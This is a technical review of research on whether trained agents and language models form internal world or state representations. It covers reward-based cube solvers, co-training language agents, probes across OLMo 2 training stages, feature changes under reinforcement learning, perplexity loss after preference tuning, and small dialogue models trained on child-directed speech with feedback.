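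*What Capable Agents Must Know* relaxes the requirement in another way, by assuming only that the agent does well on average over a set of test goals. The experiment by Richens and colleagues had already suggested that this might be enough. They built agents for a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, but the recovered probabilities were still close to the true ones on average. For agents trained on 10,000 steps of experience, the mean error was 0.066 with goals of depth 10 and 0.031 with goals of depth 200.

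### Recoverable from choices, represented inside

Suppose an assistant follows a table that lists the better button for each value of $k$. An observer could recover the probability of 0.3 from the assistant's choices, although the table doesn't contain that number and the assistant never calculates it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem establishes only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning.

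They add that the network's internal activity must encode the model too, because that activity determines the policy. This is true of the network as a whole but may not be true of any one hidden state. When the network chooses between A and B for one value of $k$, its hidden states need to contain only that choice. The probability might be recoverable only from the answers to many questions, in which case a probe on the hidden states for any single question would not find it.

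Conversely, an agent might represent its environment accurately but plan badly, and its choices would then reveal less than a probe could. Probes and choices therefore provide different kinds of evidence, and neither can replace the other.

The experiment with 20 states can't show that training on success produces a transition model, because its agents learned an explicit transition model from their experience and planned with it. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) comes closer to testing this. Its agent controls Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, and gets a reward only when the fingertip comes close to a target. The agent learns Q-values, which are estimates of the total reward still to come after each action, but isn't trained to predict the arm's next position. Even with only four targets, the researchers could recover an accurate transition model from the Q-values.

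They also varied the size of the network and trained each version ten times. Agents that collected more reward tended to have more accurate recovered models, and policies trained in those models did better on targets the agents had never seen. Larger networks might have improved both independently, so the correlation doesn't show that a better model caused the higher reward. The reward was verifiable, and no person judged the arm's movements.

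Planning is a further step, since it means using predicted consequences to choose an action. In their 2025 paper *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning*, Bush and colleagues studied a network that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban. Richens and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that planning may emerge without an explicit transition model. Neither theorem could show that a network plans in this way, because a network with the right choices stored in advance would pass the same tests.

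### Three ways to train a cube solver

Gupta and colleagues used their Rubik's Cube networks to measure how much more a network gains from training on success if it already has a state representation. The networks for the smaller cube, which has 24 coloured squares and is never more than 11 moves from solved, had 8 layers and hidden states of 512 numbers. Those for the ordinary cube, which has 54 squares and can be up to 20 moves from solved, had 16 layers and hidden states of 1,024 numbers. Each training text contained the colours of a scrambled cube and then a shortest solution, without the states in between.

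The researchers compared three training methods. In the first, the network learned only to predict the next move of the solution. In the second, it learned to predict the colour of every square after each move in a random sequence, and then to predict solutions. In the third, it learned both tasks at once from the solutions. Linear probes read the colours more accurately from the networks trained with the second and third methods. The interventions described earlier, which replace one cube with another in the hidden states, also changed these networks' moves more often.

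The networks then practised on new scrambles with a verifiable reward, using an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each scramble, the network makes eight attempts, which score 1 if they solve the cube and 0 if they don't. GRPO then makes the successful attempts more probable relative to the failed ones. The table shows how many of the ordinary cubes each network solved using at most three more moves than necessary.

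| Recipe | First half of the data | More solutions to imitate | Practice with the reward instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 14.7% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Colours first, then moves | 23.5% | 24.2% | 27.9% |
| Colours and moves together | 25.7% | 26.8% | 29.6% |

The reward helped more than further imitation in every row, and it helped the networks trained to predict colours about twice as much as the others. The second recipe had more data, because it added random moves to the solutions. The third used the same solutions as the first and added only the task of predicting colours, so its result is better evidence that the improvement came from learning the state.

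### What the reward could build on

Gupta and colleagues trained 41 networks for each cube, varying only the amount of colour prediction that came before the same short course of move training and reward practice. Probe accuracy correlated with the gain from the reward at 0.80 on the small cube and 0.35 on the ordinary one. When they sorted the networks into six groups by probe accuracy and left out the lowest group, the correlations rose to 0.94 and 0.84.

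| Probe accuracy | Gain from the reward, small cube | Gain from the reward, ordinary cube |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 0.6 points | 5.6 points |
| Second | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| Third | 17.5 | 4.9 |
| Fourth | 20.6 | 5.2 |
| Fifth | 22.3 | 5.7 |
| Highest group | 23.9 | 6.0 |

On the small cube, the networks in the lowest groups solved at most about 2% of scrambles before the practice. If all eight attempts fail, they all score 0, so the algorithm has no better attempt to reinforce. The network without any colour training solved 0.01% of cubes both before and after the practice, while the network with the most colour training improved from 12.9% to 37.7%.

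The scrambles in this experiment were at most 11 moves from solved. On the ordinary cube, the weakest networks already solved 12 to 24% of them, so they got enough rewards to learn from. Gupta and colleagues think these networks gained more than the next groups because they had more room to improve. Among the weakest networks, those with the least accurate probes gained the most.

The small cube is therefore good evidence that reward training depends on what the network has already learned, but the ordinary cube is much weaker evidence. Excluding one group after seeing the results can make a trend look cleaner than it is, and the average gains of the other five groups differ by only 1.3 points. The network without colour training gained slightly more (6.4 points) than the one with the most (6.1 points). Probe accuracy on this cube had a correlation of 0.98 with the share of scrambles a network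 could solve after the practice, mainly because the better networks were already ahead before it began.

Even the networks without colour training may have represented part of the cube. Probes recovered the colours of the squares from these networks with 39% accuracy on the small cube and 56% on the ordinary one. Some of that difference may come from the cubes. One turn moves 12 of the 24 squares on the small cube but only 20 of the 54 on the ordinary one, so the starting colours are a better guide to the current colours on the ordinary cube.

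A human judge could have compared two failed attempts, which the solved-or-not reward could not do. Such comparisons might help a network that never solves the cube, but only if the judge can tell which attempt came closer. People who don't know the cube well would probably choose the one with more matching colours, although a cube can look nearly finished and still be many moves from solved. Gupta and colleagues used no human judgements, so their results don't show whether preferences would have helped the weakest networks start learning.

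Gupta and colleagues also asked how best to divide a fixed amount of data between colour prediction and move prediction. After five training passes, the best share for colours was about one eighth on both cubes. Larger shares left the network too few solutions to learn from. With shorter training, a larger share worked better. They warn that the best split may depend on model size and training setup.

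With one eighth spent on colours, the reward helped mostly on difficult scrambles. On the small cube, the success rate rose from 16% to 64% for scrambles nine moves from solved, but fell from 97% to 95% for those five moves away.

### Learning to act and predict at the same time

The cube networks could learn colours because a program supplied the correct ones after every move. Language agents seldom have access to such a complete state, but they do see how the environment responds to each action. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, train a model on those responses during reinforcement learning. Their method, PaW, uses the attempts that the model makes anyway. For each attempt, the model learns from the reward which actions to repeat, and it also learns to predict some of the responses it received. The combined loss is

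$$L = L_{\mathrm{RL}} + \lambda L_{\mathrm{WM}}$$

where $L_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the ordinary loss for learning from rewards and $L_{\mathrm{WM}}$ measures how badly the model predicted the responses. Both terms change the same parameters. In use, the model simply chooses its next action, with no separate simulator or extra planning step.

The weight $\lambda$ is 1 minus the average reward for a task, with that reward expressed as a fraction of the maximum. It is 1 if every attempt fails, and 0.5 if half succeed fully and the rest get nothing. Training therefore emphasizes prediction most on the tasks the model does worst at. This could help in the situation that stopped the weakest cube networks, because a failed attempt still shows what each action did.

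Responses also contain details that nobody could predict, such as product codes in a shop. The usual training loss would push the model hard to learn them, because the strength of its correction is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct token. PaW uses a loss that makes the strength proportional to $p(1-p)$ instead. For a product code with a probability of 1%, this lowers it from 0.99 to about 0.01. PaW also skips tokens that the model already predicts confidently, and it selects responses to the actions the model was least certain about.

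Lu, Lin and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5 models that had already learned to follow instructions. The table shows success rates on household tasks in ALFWorld and online shopping tasks in WebShop, with GRPO and a related algorithm, GIGPO.

| Model and algorithm | ALFWorld, reward only | ALFWorld, with prediction | WebShop, reward only | WebShop, with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO | 70.0% | 77.9% | 60.6% | 68.6% |
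| 1.5 billion parameters, GIGPO | 87.6% | 90.4% | 66.2% | 75.3% |
| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 77.6% | 80.6% | 66.5% | 70.5% |
| 7 billion parameters, GIGPO | 90.8% | 91.8% | 73.8% | 76.7% |

Prediction raised every average score, and it helped the smaller model more. When a 3-billion-parameter model answered questions using a search engine, the average gain was 0.9 points with GRPO and 3 points with GIGPO. These gains are consistent with the cube results, but a higher success rate could mean either that the model now represents rooms and shops more accurately or that it makes better use of its existing representations. Researchers would need to fit new probes before and after training to tell which, as in the earlier comparisons between training stages.

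All the rewards came from the environments, not from people's preferences. The method would be hard to apply to ordinary preference data, because a comparison between two single replies doesn't include what happened after either one. To learn what happens after it offers a table at eight, a restaurant assistant would need a record of what the customer wrote next or what the booking system did.

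## What preference training changes inside a pretrained model

OLMo 2's developers published copies of its 7-billion-parameter version from each stage of training, so researchers can check what changed between stages. The four copies are the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, the model after DPO, and the final model, which was also trained on verifiable rewards. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested all four on the noun-and-action task, in which the model has to identify the action that the prompt paired with a given noun.

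### One model at four stages

| Stage | Wrong answers in 400 trials | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 194 | 78.7% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 58 | 95.3% |
| After DPO | 49 | about the same |
| Final model | 48 | about the same |

Of the 146 errors that disappeared between the first copy and the last, 136 disappeared during supervised fine-tuning and 9 during DPO. The drop during DPO, from 58 errors to 49, is small enough to be luck if the trials at each stage were independent. Probe accuracy also stopped rising after fine-tuning. If DPO improved this model's record of which action goes with which noun, the improvement was too small to detect here.

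Much of the record existed before any of these stages. In the base model, the probe found the right action 79% of the time, although the model answered correctly in only about half the trials. Fine-tuning raised the correlation between the probe's ranking of the possible actions and the model's own ranking from 0.37 to 0.67. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from better use of information that the base model already had.

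This is still weak evidence about DPO in general. By the time DPO started, only 58 errors remained and the probe had less than 5 percentage points to gain. If DPO had come first, it might have removed many of the same errors. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that the comparison is observational, so it can't isolate the effect of one training objective or establish which stage formed the representation. Their public release also omits the raw data behind these figures. The task is narrow too. Its pairings are arbitrary and never change, so a model could do well on it and still fail to replace two guests with four.

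The form of the prompt may also favour the tuned models. It ends with "The task for [noun] is:", which is in effect a question, and supervised fine-tuning trains a model to answer questions. A tuned model may therefore be more likely to carry the answer to the last token, where the probe reads. The base model may store the same pairing at earlier tokens, as the restaurant models stored "cheap" at the word where the customer wrote it. Probing those earlier tokens at each stage would help show whether tuning improves the stored pairing or only moves it to the last token.

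In another case from the same paper, further training made recall worse. Over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's accuracy on prompts with ten pairs fell from 59% to 51%, while the accuracy of a probe tested on separate trials showed no detectable trend. Pushing the hidden state towards the probe's answer recovered part of the lost accuracy. These results would fit a model that kept the record but got worse at using it. However, when the probe was refitted at each checkpoint, in the measurement described earlier, its accuracy fell by 7 points, almost as much as the model's own accuracy fell here. The test that found no trend used 300 trials at each of a few steps, so it could have missed a decline of that size.

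### Features that appear and disappear

A probe can only detect changes in something the experimenter chose to look for. To find other changes, researchers train a separate network to represent each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large set. They call these directions features, and many of them respond to something recognizable, such as a line break or a unit of measurement. A network that does this for one model is called a sparse autoencoder. A crosscoder represents two models at once, and each feature has a matching pair of directions, one in each model.

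Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used crosscoders to compare tuned models with their base models. If $d_k^{\text{base}}$ and $d_k^{\text{tuned}}$ are the two directions for feature $k$, the measure is

$$\frac{\lVert d_k^{\text{tuned}}\rVert_1}{\lVert d_k^{\text{base}}\rVert_1 + \lVert d_k^{\text{tuned}}\rVert_1}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. A feature that both models have in equal strength gets 0.5. A feature that only the tuned model has gets a value near 1, and one that disappeared in training gets a value near 0.

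The experiment used two Qwen base models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, and trained copies of each in two ways on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate full solutions written by a 32-billion-parameter model. The other was trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and rewarded only when its final answer was right. Most features scored near 0.5 in both copies. Imitation produced many features above 0.8 and a noticeable number near 0, while reinforcement learning produced few at either end. The features most specific to imitation appeared early in training and mostly stayed, whereas those most specific to reinforcement learning kept changing until near the end.

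On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, imitation raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 40% to 69%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 71%. The copies also differed outside mathematics. On common-sense questions, imitation lowered the score from 78% to 30%, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 76%.

Shi and colleagues attribute such differences to the training method alone, because the starting model and the problems were the same. But the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, was 50 times higher for imitation, and that by itself could replace more features. The crosscoders also covered only a middle layer. Imitating another model's long solutions also differs from learning to answer customers, so the result may not carry over to the fine-tuning stage of OLMo 2, which improved recall.

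Shi and colleagues then looked at questions that the reinforcement-trained model got right and the base model got wrong, and picked out the features that were more active in the trained model across all their non-mathematical tests. They found 50 in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one. Amplifying these features in the base models fixed between 12.5% and 56% of the questions, depending on the model and the test. They conclude that the base models already had the necessary knowledge. However, the base model was wrong on every one of these questions, so any disturbance that made it choose at random among four options would fix a quarter of them. On one four-option science test, amplification fixed 36% of the questions for the smaller model and only 12.5% for the larger.

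### Small changes near the output

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked how a model's features changed during training. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that already followed instructions and trained it on mathematics, rewarding correct answers given in a required format, such as inside a box. They saved 13 copies over 600 steps and trained one sparse autoencoder on the hidden states of all 13, so that each feature meant the same thing at every step. They measured each feature's change by subtracting its average activity in the starting model from its average activity in the final copy.

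About ten features accounted for most of the change. The largest change was more than four times as big at layer 27 of 28 as at layer 6. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the marks around formulas. Some that grew weaker responded to the people, objects and units in the problem. Many features can change slightly even when the average change is small, and by the end about 28% of the active features differed from those in the starting model.

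Formatting matters because the strict score counts a correct answer only if it is in the wrapper, whereas the lenient score counts it with or without the wrapper.

| Model | Strict score | Lenient score | Answers in the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Before, with the strengthened features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

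The reward more than tripled the strict score, but the model was only slightly better at reaching the right answer. Adding the directions of the strengthened features to the starting model reproduced the effect without any training. In another test, worked examples in the prompt raised a base model's score on a set of school-level problems from 40% to 75%, almost as high as the 76% it reached after reinforcement learning. On harder problems, the examples raised the score only from 36% to 45%, compared with 61% after training.

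Longer training had a larger effect, raising the lenient score from 30% to 41% after 2,000 further steps. Du and colleagues also found a set of features that the model needs for arithmetic. Deleting them lowered accuracy on the school-level problems from 36% to 24%, while deleting random sets of the same size had almost no effect. But adding these features to the starting model recovered only a small part of the gain from training. The trained model kept them active throughout a solution, while in the starting model their activity faded. Adding a fixed vector apparently can't reproduce this sustained activity.

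### DPO beside other methods

Both of those studies used verifiable rewards, and neither includes any preferences. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, include one model trained with DPO. They measured connections rather than features. Each part of a transformer adds its output to the hidden states, and later parts read the sum, so one can treat every route from an earlier part to a later one as a connection. If $O$ is the output of the earlier part and $H$ the hidden state that the later part reads, the importance of the connection is approximately

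$$-\langle \nabla_H L,\; O\rangle$$

Here $L$ is the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to its own answer, and $\nabla_H L$ measures how $L$ responds to small changes in $H$. The product estimates how much removing $O$ from $H$ would change $L$. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass, while removing the connections one at a time would take thousands of passes.

The researchers compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, using only problems that both members of a pair solved. The table shows the results on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, for the longest stretch of text that fitted in memory. Diversity is the entropy of the connection strengths, which is higher when the strengths vary more.

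| Starting model | Further training | Change in average strength | Diversity before | Diversity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | GRPO | +13% | 0.137 | 0.323 |
| Mistral | PPO | +20% | 0.169 | 0.266 |
| Distilled Qwen | GRPO | +15% | 0.160 | 0.264 |
| Qwen2.5 | DPO | −1% | 0.114 | 0.128 |

PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older reinforcement learning algorithm, here used a learned reward model that scores each step of a solution. On the other two sets of problems, DPO again did not consistently raise the average strength of the connections, and on one of them diversity was slightly lower after DPO for longer texts. Like the other methods, DPO did make the connections less dominated by a few very strong ones.

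Zhang and colleagues think the source of the answers explains the difference. With GRPO and PPO, the model writes new answers throughout training and learns from them. DPO learns from pairs of answers collected beforehand or refreshed only occasionally. When the researchers changed how varied the answers were during reinforcement learning, the model's internals changed as they had expected. If they are right, the difference depends on whether the answers are fresh or stored and has little to do with preferences as such. RLHF with a reward model also learns from fresh answers, so its internal changes might resemble GRPO's more than DPO's.

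With only one DPO pair, the effect of DPO can't be separated from the effects of the model and data used. The measure also doesn't directly track a state representation. Stronger or more varied connections might help a model keep track of a booking, or might only make its wording more flexible. All the tests were on mathematics, so the closest evidence about a represented state after DPO is still the small drop from 58 errors to 49.

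### Predicting and acting

A more visible effect of this training is that the model gets worse at its original task. Li and colleagues first described this as a trade-off, in *Predicting vs. Acting*. Their main measure was perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_T$, it is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

where $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gave to each token after seeing the ones before it. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens each time. So does a model that gives one token 1/2 and the next 1/8. The lower the number, the better the prediction.

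The higher perplexity of the preference-trained Llama 2 and OLMo models appeared on chat data and also on web pages, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and news, including papers and news published after the models were built. It persisted after further training on the same kind of text. Preference training might have distorted the probabilities without changing the order of the candidate tokens. To test this, the researchers used story passages in which the model has to predict the last word, and counted how many wrong tokens it ranked above the right one.

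| Llama 2 version | Last word right | Average number of wrong guesses first |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, base | 68.4% | 7.6 |
| 7 billion parameters, preference-trained | 56.7% | 10.0 |
| 70 billion parameters, base | 67.6% | 6.2 |
| 70 billion parameters, preference-trained | 66.5% | 8.6 |

The order had changed as well, though the larger model found the right word almost as often as before.

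Preference-trained models predict their own text much better than base models do. When they continued text they had written, the most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 90%, compared with well under 70% for base models. To find the source of this certainty, Li and colleagues collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. For a typical prompt, 60 of the preference-trained model's 100 answers contained the same sequence of ten tokens. Longer shared passages appeared in the same order across answers, with different wording between them. The base model's answers had no such structure, even though the researchers had matched the overall variety of the two models' wording.

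Li and colleagues argue that narrowing the range of text a model might write helps it act. To write several hundred tokens towards one goal, a model has to be able to predict roughly what it will write later, which it can do only if the possibilities are narrow. But a good predictor of human writing has to leave them as open as they are in that writing. They think a model with limited capacity can't fully do both, and suggest combining a base model for prediction with a tuned one for action.

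The argument is weaker because one network can continue text in different ways. Karvonen's chess models, for example, predicted moves that matched the skill of the players in each game. A language model could likewise write predictable replies as an assistant and still predict other people's documents well, if it can tell which task it is doing. Preference training doesn't reward it for keeping the ability to predict documents, so part of the loss of that ability may come from how developers train models now. They could test this by mixing ordinary text prediction into preference training.

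Later work has found the same loss in other models and tests. *BehaviorBox* (2025) reports that perplexity was more than 4 points higher for the chat version of a 7-billion-parameter Llama than for its base model, and nearly 3 points higher for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo after DPO. The tuned models were better at predicting conversational phrases and common expressions such as "have a word with", while the base models were better at predicting things like source references and particular names. *Information Capacity* (2025) measures how far a model can compress plain text, which tests the same ability because a token that the model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. It finds that post-training, meaning all training after next-token prediction, makes modern models worse at this. Some of the base models in that comparison had already been trained on artificial instruction data, so they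 were not purely text predictors.

Three papers from 2026 extend the question from people's texts to their behaviour. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* finds that base models in the Qwen family match human behaviour better with each generation, but that post-training makes the match worse. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* compares 120 pairs of base and aligned models on predicting what people choose in strategic games, and concludes that alignment makes models reflect how people should choose rather than how they do. According to *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, this effect can occur even if people wrote all the replies and made all the judgements, because people prefer replies that differ from the ones they usually give.

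For example, suppose 60% of restaurant staff would answer a request for a table on a fully booked evening with "Sorry, we're full", and 40% would offer another time. If judges prefer the offer and its reward is $2\beta$ higher, ideal preference training multiplies its odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4, and the model then offers another time in 83% of cases. This makes it a better assistant, but it now models restaurant staff less accurately because only 40% of them would make the offer.

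### Losing the words or losing the booking

A tuned model's worse text prediction would matter for its state representation only if the model had lost track of the situation. Suppose a real waiter writes "All set, four", where "All set" and "four" are each one token. A base model gives "All set" a probability of 20%, because people confirm bookings in many ways, and then gives "four" 80%. A tuned model nearly always begins with "Done", so it gives "All set" only 1%, but it then gives "four" 99%. The base model's perplexity is $1/\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8} = 2.5$, and the tuned model's is $1/\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99}$, or about 10. The tuned model's perplexity is about four times higher, even though it gives the correct number of guests a higher probability.

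Li and colleagues leave open whether the lost predictions are gone from the network or only unused near the output. They trained linear probes on layer 28 of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to predict the next few tokens of a text. The base model's hidden states predicted the preference-trained model's text better than the preference-trained model's hidden states predicted the base model's text. They take this as a sign that the preference-trained model may contain only part of what the base model contains. But the preference-trained model's text is more repetitive and so easier to predict, which could explain the result even if the model lost no information about the situation.

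The story passages come closer to testing whether a model tracks the situation, since the last word often depends on the characters and objects mentioned earlier. On these passages, the smaller model lost 12 points and the larger one only 1. The smaller model may have become worse at following stories, or it may have become more likely to end a passage as an assistant would. A probe for the characters and objects in each passage, fitted separately to each model, could distinguish these explanations. In the OLMo 2 comparison, which did use probes, recall improved greatly between the base model and the final one. Measuring perplexity on the same four copies would show whether a model can get worse at predicting text during the same stage of training that improves its ability to report what the text contains.

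## Small dialogue models trained with feedback

OLMo 2 had already learned from trillions of words before developers trained it on preferences, so it is hard to say what the preferences added. With a small model, researchers can choose every word of the training text. They can train one copy on the text alone, give another copy feedback as well, and attribute any reliable difference to the feedback. If the text is no more than a child might hear, the experiment also bears on the old question in psychology of how much children learn from the way adults respond to them.

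### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM is a competition to train language models on at most 100 million words, which its organizers consider a human-sized amount. *BabyLM Turns 3* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) announced an interaction track, in which a larger model may teach the small one. The teacher's text counts towards the student's 100 million words, and the student gets no access to the teacher's parameters, hidden states or output probabilities. The student itself may write at most 100 million words during training.

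The organizers built two example baselines. In one, a reward model learns from transcripts of families to predict when an adult will answer a child with a request for clarification, such as "what?". The student model then generates utterances and is rewarded for those that the reward model predicts won't prompt such a request. Very short and very long utterances score −1. Without the penalty for short ones, the student might learn to avoid these requests by producing almost nothing.

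In the other baseline, the student is GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, and the teacher is a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. The student completes a passage, and the teacher rewrites the completion to make it more grammatical, coherent and relevant. The student first learns to predict the teacher's version and then, by a method similar to DPO, to prefer that version to its own. The teacher's version therefore supplies both new text and a preference, and the student's final score can't show how much each contributed.

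### A model trained on family conversations

In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained llamalogue, a model with 135 million parameters, only on conversation. The training data was 10 million words from CHILDES, a large collection of transcribed talk between children and adults. Each training text contains three consecutive turns with speaker labels. In one, the child says "all gone", the mother asks where the kitty is, and the child says "all gone" again.

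The researchers then trained copies of llamalogue with DPO. The model learned to prefer a child's real reply to a caregiver over a reply taken at random from elsewhere in the transcripts. The researchers matched the two replies in length and removed pairs in which the child repeated the caregiver's words, so the model could not rely on length or repetition. They used 18,000 pairs for training and kept 8,000 for testing. For another copy, they had a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters write the preferred replies, instructing it to answer as a young child would.

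Four more copies learned by reinforcement learning with PPO. They wrote their own replies to caregivers' utterances, and each copy had a different reward:

- the share of words in common with a reply that Llama 3.2 wrote to the same utterance;
- similarity in meaning to that reply, as measured by a separate network;
- a score from 0 to 5 for fit and fluency, from an OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters;
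- the probability that Llama 3.2 gave to the reply, compared with ten replies of its own.

For the last of these, if $k$ of Llama's ten replies are no more probable than the small model's reply, the reward is

$$r = 2\,\frac{k}{10} - 1$$

The average reward rose during training from about 0.2 to about 0.6, which means a typical reply matched or beat six of the ten at the start and eight by the end. This gain is less impressive than it sounds because the formula uses the probability of the whole reply, which every additional word lowers, so "yeah" has an advantage over a full sentence.

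The table shows how the copies did on four tests, in percent. Guessing gives 50% in the first three columns.

| Model | Fitting reply | Grammar (BLiMP) | World knowledge (EWoK) | Entity tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llamalogue, before feedback | 64.3 | 56.1 | 50.2 | 30.7 |
| DPO, real replies preferred | 68.4 | 55.6 | 50.1 | 32.7 |
| DPO, Llama's replies preferred | 64.9 | 55.5 | 50.8 | 31.3 |
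| Reward for shared words | 62.0 | 55.1 | 49.7 | 16.2 |
| Reward for similar meaning | 61.1 | 56.4 | 49.6 | 34.6 |
| Reward from OLMo's score | 60.6 | 55.3 | 50.1 | 36.0 |
| Reward from Llama's probabilities | 63.7 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 34.1 |
| BabyLM baseline with teacher's corrections | 58.1 | 72.2 | 51.9 | 28.1 |

In the first test, the model has to give the child's real reply a higher probability than the random one. BLiMP tests grammar in the same way, with pairs like "The cats are asleep" and "The cat are asleep". EWoK (Elements of World Knowledge) compares sentences that differ in whether they fit basic facts about the world. The entity-tracking test is Kim and Schuster's task with objects in boxes.

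After DPO on real replies, the model chose the fitting reply about 4 percentage points more often. The test had 8,000 pairs, so chance in selecting them might explain a gain of one or two points but is unlikely to explain four. However, the researchers ran this training only once. None of the four rewards improved the score, either on this test or on a second version that matched the replies by tokens instead of words.

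This doesn't show that DPO is better than PPO. The successful DPO copy learned from pairs containing real children's replies, and the test uses the same kind of pair. All four rewards depended on another language model, as did the DPO copy that hardly improved. Padovani and colleagues suspect that current models can imitate the surface of children's talk but not real exchanges. The artificial pairs may also contain a shortcut. Llama wrote every preferred reply and a real child produced every rejected one, so a model can tell them apart by style without considering whether either fits the conversation. During training, the model separated these pairs more sharply than the natural ones.

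The rewards also had problems. If Llama answers the question about the kitty with "under the bed", the reply "all gone" shares no words with it and scores close to zero, even though it is what the child said. OLMo almost never gave a 0 or a 5, and its average score rose by only about half a point before it began to fall. Training was sometimes unstable, so the researchers evaluated the copy trained on OLMo's scores at an early stage. They also had not searched extensively for good training settings. The failure of these four rewards is therefore weak evidence against rewards for communication in general.

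Even the successful DPO result may come partly from new text, as in the BabyLM baseline, because llamalogue had not seen the preferred replies before. Training a copy only to predict those 18,000 preferred replies would show whether the rejected replies contributed anything.

### Choosing a reply without tracking the cat

This test doesn't require a better model of the situation, although one could in principle lead to better replies. The question "where's the kitty?" calls for a place or for news that the cat has gone. A model that has learned this will rank "all gone" above "two blue ones" without representing a cat. Each item contains only one utterance and a reply, so the model has no earlier conversation to keep track of.

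A test of dialogue state would need two replies that both suit the last question. Suppose the mother says that the cat is under the bed, talks about lunch, and then asks where the cat is. A model that has kept track of the conversation should prefer "under the bed" to "in the garden". In the restaurant, the model would choose between "a table for four" and "a table for two" some time after the customer has changed the number.

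The EWoK scores provide no evidence that feedback improved the models' knowledge of the world. All the llamalogue versions scored between 49.6% and 50.8%, so they were effectively guessing both before and after the feedback. Even the BabyLM baseline, which was trained on the full BabyLM text, reached only 51.9%. Because every model was effectively guessing, the test couldn't have detected a small improvement.

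Entity tracking looks more promising, because its scores range from 16% to 36%. But the rewards may have changed only which kind of answer the model prefers, without OLMo's score teaching it to follow objects or the reward for shared words destroying that ability. Llamalogue is much smaller than the Pythia models from which probes could read even simple binding. The BabyLM baseline also scored lower than llamalogue on entity tracking, although its grammar was far better. Breaking down the results by the number of moves that affect each box would help to separate tracking from copying.

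### Learning from adults' reactions

Adults seldom tell children outright that a sentence is ungrammatical, but their reactions can indicate it. Nikolaus, Prévot and Fourtassi found in *Communicative Feedback in Response to Children’s Grammatical Errors* (2023) that caregivers are more likely to ask for clarification after an ungrammatical utterance and more likely to acknowledge a grammatical one. In *Learning Grammar from Caregiver Feedback* (2026), Fourtassi gives the example of a child who says "Need some milk", hears "Hm?" from the caregiver, and tries again with "I need some milk".

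Nikolaus and Fourtassi turned such requests into a reward in *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations* (2025), much as in the BabyLM baseline. They compared models trained on adults' speech to children with copies that also learned from the reward. The copies' utterances were more grammatical, but the copies did no better on demanding tests of grammar.

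Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) published a larger comparison, *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning*, in September. They trained a two-layer version of GPT-2 on 100,000, 1 million or 10 million words of adults' speech from CHILDES. The model's hidden states have 512 numbers, which gives it roughly 9 million parameters if its other settings are standard. The researchers then trained separate reward models to predict different reactions to a child's utterance, and used PPO to train the small model on each reward. For each amount of text, they repeated the experiment with three random seeds for pretraining, three for reward training and three for generation, which makes their results more reliable than those of a single run.

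One of the reactions is structural alignment, which means that the adult reuses the child's sentence structure. Let $C$ be the set of pairs of neighbouring parts of speech in the child's utterance and $A$ the same for the adult's reply. The score is

$$\frac{|C \cap A|}{\max(|C|, |A|)}$$

"I want milk" contains the pairs pronoun–verb and verb–noun. If the adult answers "You want milk now", the reply contains both pairs plus noun–adverb, so the score is 2/3.

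The table shows, in percentage points, how much each reward changed the probability that an utterance by the model was grammatical. An automatic classifier judged the utterances, and the figures adjust for utterance length and made-up words.

| Reaction that the reward favours | After 1 million words | After 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Adult reuses the child's sentence structure | +7.7 | +6.0 |
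| Adult does not ask for clarification | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Adult acknowledges the utterance | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| Adult responds warmly | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Adult's reply is close in meaning | −9.2 | −6.1 |

The effect of acknowledgements was not statistically significant. Liu and colleagues think structural alignment works because adults, as competent speakers, reuse more of a well-formed sentence than of a malformed one. The reward for closeness in meaning may have backfired because it doesn't distinguish agreement from correction, and adults often repeat a child's sentence with the mistake corrected. If a child says "he eated it" and the adult answers "he ate it", the two sentences mean the same, so the reward favours the mistake.

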